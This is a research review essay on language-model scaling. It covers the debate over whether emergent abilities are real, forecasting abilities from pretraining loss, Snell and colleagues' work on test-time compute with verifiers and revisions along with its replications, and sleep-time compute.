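Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence is a mirage. If an answer counts as right only when every part is right, the score can jump even though the model has been improving steadily. A smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, should then show gradual progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the objection.

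Snell and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. It also stayed flat and then rose, so the all-or-nothing score had not created the bend. They add that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. For example, a program that almost works may be of no use. Their result is a good answer for these two tasks, but it does not show that emergence is real everywhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a sensible middle position, that the choice of metric partly explains many reported jumps while others reflect real transitions.

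Later work supports the view that some jumps are real but complicates the forecasts. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small Qwen model, randomly reset part of the last layers differently in each, and trained them all on the same mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the copies split into two groups. One stayed near 0% accuracy because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they used a smooth measure instead. A larger Qwen model learned the format every time.

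Some of what "emerges" on MMLU may therefore be just the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which a few hundred finetuning examples could easily teach. This explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models as they learned simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time in each training run, as the model learned where to direct its attention. Copying the later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint gave it most of the ability. Snell and Zhong had studied a similar bottleneck in 2021, in their work on how models begin to learn attention.

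If the point at which a training run acquires an ability depends on chance, a formula based on loss alone can't predict that point exactly. Snell and colleagues report a range of likely values, but they derive it from checkpoints of one training run, so it leaves out the variation between runs. The problem may be smaller for larger models, which learned more reliably in both later studies.

### Later tests of the method

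No independent test of the formula seems to have appeared by late 2026. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the paper among several approaches to forecasting but does not test it. The formula assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, and there is better evidence on that assumption. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier work which found that it holds across model sizes and designs, as long as the pretraining data is the same. They also cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale.

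The assumption fails when the data differs. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on hard benchmarks. A combination of measures of how well each model predicted the steps of expert solutions reached 0.81. This does not contradict the results of Snell and colleagues, who worked within one series of models at a time. But developers usually change their data from one generation to the next, so a forecast fitted to the old models may be off for the new ones.

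## When computation at answering time can replace pretraining

If finetuning mostly adds narrow skills and the supply of text for pretraining is finite, developers need another way to make models better at hard problems. During his internship at Google DeepMind, Snell studied one option, which is to use more computation when the model answers. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, asked how best to use a fixed amount of computation on a single question, and whether a small model that uses it well can beat a much larger model that answers straight away.

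Some researchers had found that models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them, but others had found that this hardly worked in mathematics. Snell and his co-authors compared several ways of using extra computation at answering time. They tested them on one model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, released in 2023, and one benchmark, MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected the extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to reason from it.

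### Searching with a verifier

Their first method leaves the model unchanged and uses a verifier to pick out good solutions. The verifier scores every step of a solution as well as the final answer. To train it, they estimated how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer by having the model finish the solution from that step many times. They had first tried training it on a public set of human ratings, but that verifier was easy to fool, probably because the rated solutions came from GPT-4.

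They tried three ways of using the verifier:

- Best-of-N: the model writes N complete solutions. The verifier scores them, and the answer with the highest total score wins. Three solutions that reach the answer 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 therefore beat a single solution that reaches 15 with a score of 0.9.
- Beam search: the model writes, for example, 16 versions of the first step. The verifier keeps the best four, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.
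- Lookahead search: this is beam search, except that the model writes up to k further steps before the verifier judges the current one. It costs k + 1 times as much.

Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N when the model could make only a few attempts, but often worse when it could make many. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. This is probably because a stronger search is also better at finding the verifier's mistakes. Some of the solutions the search selected ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

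### Revising answers

The other method changes what the model writes. Just asking a model to correct itself rarely helps with reasoning, so Snell and colleagues finetuned PaLM 2-S* to revise its own answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so the model would learn to find and fix a mistake instead of starting again.

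The model kept improving beyond four revisions, although it had never been trained on longer sequences. However, it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the chain instead of taking the last one. With this selection step, revising one answer N times worked slightly better than writing N separate answers.

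### Matching the method to the question

The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model being tested. Snell and his coauthors measured difficulty by having the model answer each question 2,048 times and sorting the questions into five equal groups by success rate.

Beam search got worse on the two easiest groups of questions as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and nothing helped much on the hardest group. Revisions worked best on easy questions when the whole budget went into a single chain. Harder questions needed several separate chains, probably because the first attempt was more likely to have taken the wrong approach.

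The paper's "compute-optimal" strategy uses the method that works best for each difficulty group. Snell and his coauthors chose the methods on one half of the test questions and measured the strategy's accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves. With search, 16 attempts came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64, and with revisions, 64 attempts beat best-of-N with 256. The paper's claim of a fourfold saving in computation is based on these results.

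The fourfold saving leaves out the computation needed to measure difficulty, which takes 2,048 attempts per question. The strategy saves 48 attempts in the first example and 192 in the second. Snell and his coauthors also estimated difficulty from the verifier's scores, with similar results in most cases. This version doesn't need the correct answers, but it still needs the 2,048 attempts. They point out that a search could reuse those attempts, or that someone could train a model to predict difficulty directly. Without a method that takes far less computation, the fourfold figure is better read as what could be saved if difficulty were known in advance than as a saving available to a developer.

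### A small model against one 14 times larger

To compare test-time compute with pretraining, the paper puts both in FLOPs. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and writing D tokens of answers takes about 2ND. (N here is the model's size, not the number of attempts.) A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the small model gets the same total budget, it can spend k times its normal amount on answers:

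6N × D(pretraining) + k × 2N × D(answers) = M × [6N × D(pretraining) + 2N × D(answers)]

Solving for k gives

k = M + (3/R)(M − 1)

where R is the number of answering tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, M, is what the developer saves by running a smaller model. The second is the saving on pretraining, spread over all the answers the model will ever write, so it shrinks as the model gets more use.

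For M = 14, the paper's three values of R give these budgets:

| R | Use of the model | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Few answers | 258 |
| 0.79 | About as many answering tokens as pretraining tokens | 63 |
| 22 | Heavy use | 16 |

A model that will answer few questions can therefore make about 258 attempts at each, while one that will answer many can make only about 16. The results depend heavily on the number of questions. The next table covers three of the nine combinations of difficulty and use, and shows how much more or less accurate the small model was than the large one, in relative terms.

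| Questions and use | Revisions | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, few answers | +21.6% | +19.1% |
| Medium questions, R near 1 | +3.5% | −35.6% |
| Hard questions, heavy use | −37.2% | −52.9% |

Across all nine combinations, the small model beat the larger one in six when it used revisions. When it used search, it won only three, tied one and lost five. The paper's title therefore fairly describes the results for revisions but not for search. The authors conclude that computation at answering time can't replace pretraining computation one for one, and that pretraining is probably the better use of computation when questions are hard or the model is heavily used.

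Commercial chatbots are normally used heavily. The favourable cases are more like a laboratory using a model to generate training data for itself, an application the authors had in mind.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, uses a slightly different formula. It doubles the compute for answering to 4ND to include the verifier, which gives k = M + (1.5/R)(M − 1). The values of R are half as large, at 0.08, 0.40 and 11, so the budgets are still 258, 63 and 16. The formula seems to count a verifier for the large model too, although that model gives a single answer and does not need one. Without the large model's verifier, the small model's budget under heavy use would fall from 16 to about 9, which would make pretraining look even better.

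The researchers may also have favoured the small model by making the large model bigger without training it on more data. Developers usually increase both, but the researchers left that comparison to later work. They also didn't let the large model search or revise, so the experiment does not show which mixture of size and thinking time is best.

### Replications and qualifications

The original experiments tested only one model, which is now old, and only on mathematics problems. Snell and colleagues say they do not know how far the findings extend beyond mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check. They cite two later projects as independent reproductions. Both used open models but also tested only mathematics.

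The earlier one, *Scaling test-time compute*, was published in 2024 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The company found that Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could beat versions with 8 and 70 billion on 500 MATH problems. Beam search with 4 attempts matched best-of-N with 16, but it again did worse than best-of-N on easy problems with large budgets. Hugging Face attributed part of this to a loss of variety, because once one step got a high score, all the surviving solutions descended from it. Splitting the search into separate trees helped.

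This was not a fully independent check, since the team thanks Snell and Kumar for many discussions and for details of their implementation. The size comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because the smallest model relied on a verifier as large as the model it was compared with. The verifier was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face shows how test-time scaling helps small language models*.

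Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with several verifiers. With search, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.6% on the same 500 problems, compared with 71.4% for the 405-billion-parameter version answering once. It also scored higher on the 2024 AIME competition, 30.0% to 23.3%, but the difference was two problems out of 30. A 1-billion-parameter model with 512 attempts beat the 405-billion-parameter model on MATH but lost to it on AIME.

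Their results qualify the original paper in several ways:

- The verifier matters a great deal. The DeepMind team trained theirs on their own model's solutions. Some verifiers trained on another model's solutions guided the search so badly that a simple majority vote did better.
- The best method changes with the size of the model. Small models gained most from checking every step, while best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level for models with about 72 billion parameters.
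- Five equal difficulty groups make little sense for a strong model. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 76% of the problems more than 80% of the time, so some of its "hard" questions would really be easy. Liu and colleagues used fixed success rates instead.

They also report that gains shrink as models improve. Search raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen only from 83.8% to 91.8%, partly because the larger model had less room to improve. Search still removed about half of the larger model's errors, so the result is weak evidence that extra computation does little for strong models.

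### How reasoning models differ

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also improve by using more computation on each answer. Their developers used RL to train them to write one long chain of reasoning, an approach Liu and colleagues call "internal" scaling. The DeepMind team instead studied "external" scaling, in which the model's parameters stay fixed while a separate program draws many samples and a verifier chooses among them.

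The revision method also trains the model to improve on its earlier attempts within one sequence, and the published paper describes long reasoning as similar in spirit. But the revision model learned by copying prepared sequences of complete answers rather than by RL, and it still needed a verifier or a vote to choose the final answer. Snell later worked on RL for longer reasoning in e3.

OpenAI released o1 about a month after the preprint appeared, so the paper is very unlikely to have led to it. Snell and colleagues say only that models like o1 strengthen their general claim that extra test-time compute works, and that they did not analyse the approach these models use.

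Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the reasoning version by finetuning a Qwen model on R1's solutions.

| Model and method | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one answer | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary model with search | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Reasoning model, one answer | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Reasoning model with search | 95.2 | 83.3 |

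Search nearly closed the gap on MATH, though it relied on a 72-billion-parameter verifier. On the harder competition, training the model to reason helped far more. Search then added another 20 points, so the two approaches can be combined.

The DeepMind paper's compute formula does not cover this situation well. It has one term for pretraining and one for answering, but none for the RL that teaches a model to reason or for the stronger model that supplies its examples. How to divide a compute budget is still a good question, but a developer can now divide it among at least three uses.

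### Working before the question arrives

The last part of Snell's dissertation is about the delay and repeated work that test-time compute causes. Context distillation stores the results of earlier computation in the model's parameters, while his other method, sleep-time compute, puts them in the prompt.

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, start from the fact that a model often has the relevant material long before it gets a question. A coding assistant can already read the codebase, for example, and a chatbot has the conversation so far. Kevin Lin and Snell were joint first authors, and most of the team worked at Letta, a company that builds AI agents with long-term memory. The method has two steps:

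1. While the model would otherwise be idle, it reads the context, c, predicts what somebody might ask, and writes a new version, c′, with useful conclusions already worked out.
2. When a question arrives, the model answers it from c′ with a much smaller budget.

One of their test problems describes a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model is later asked for how many stack sizes up to 2,024 Bob can guarantee a win. Before it gets that question, it could work out that the player to move loses whenever the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. It would then only have to count those sizes, of which there are 809.

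The researchers made their main test sets by splitting existing mathematics problems in two this way. One has 7,500 school word problems, and the other has 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. On both, the models with preparation reached the same accuracy using about a fifth of the usual test-time tokens. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on AIME. On the word problems, however, five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

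These figures include only the tokens the model writes after the question arrives. To study total cost, Lin and colleagues had another model write about ten extra questions for each word problem. When ten questions shared a context, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. This assumes that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, because fast responses need more expensive computing.

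Whether preparation saves money depends on the assumed tenfold price difference. In an invented example, an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, preparation cuts this to 200, and the preparation itself takes 20,000. If answering tokens cost ten units each and preparation tokens cost one, an ordinary answer costs 10,000 units. With preparation, each answer costs 2,000 units plus its share of the 20,000, for a total of 4,000 if there are ten questions and 22,000 if there is only one. If all tokens cost the same, preparation more than doubles the cost even with ten questions. The method reliably reduces waiting, but it saves money only if many questions follow or idle computing is cheap.

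It also works less well in several situations:

- Preparation helps less when the question is hard to predict. The authors used another language model to estimate how predictable each question was from its context, and the advantage grew with predictability.
- With a large test-time budget, ordinary reasoning did slightly better on the word problems. The authors suspect that the prepared notes contain distracting material.
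- OpenAI's o1 gained little on the AIME problems, unlike the other three reasoning models they tested.

They also tried a more realistic task, in which an agent explores a software repository before it learns which feature to add. This preparation saved up to about a third of the test-time tokens when budgets were small. With large budgets, an agent that had not prepared did better, perhaps because the prepared one tended to edit too many files. The score only measured whether the agent changed the same files as the human programmers, not whether the code worked.

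In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Pan, Snell and others took a different approach to reducing delay. They trained a model to split its reasoning into several threads that run at the same time, and to determine when to do so.
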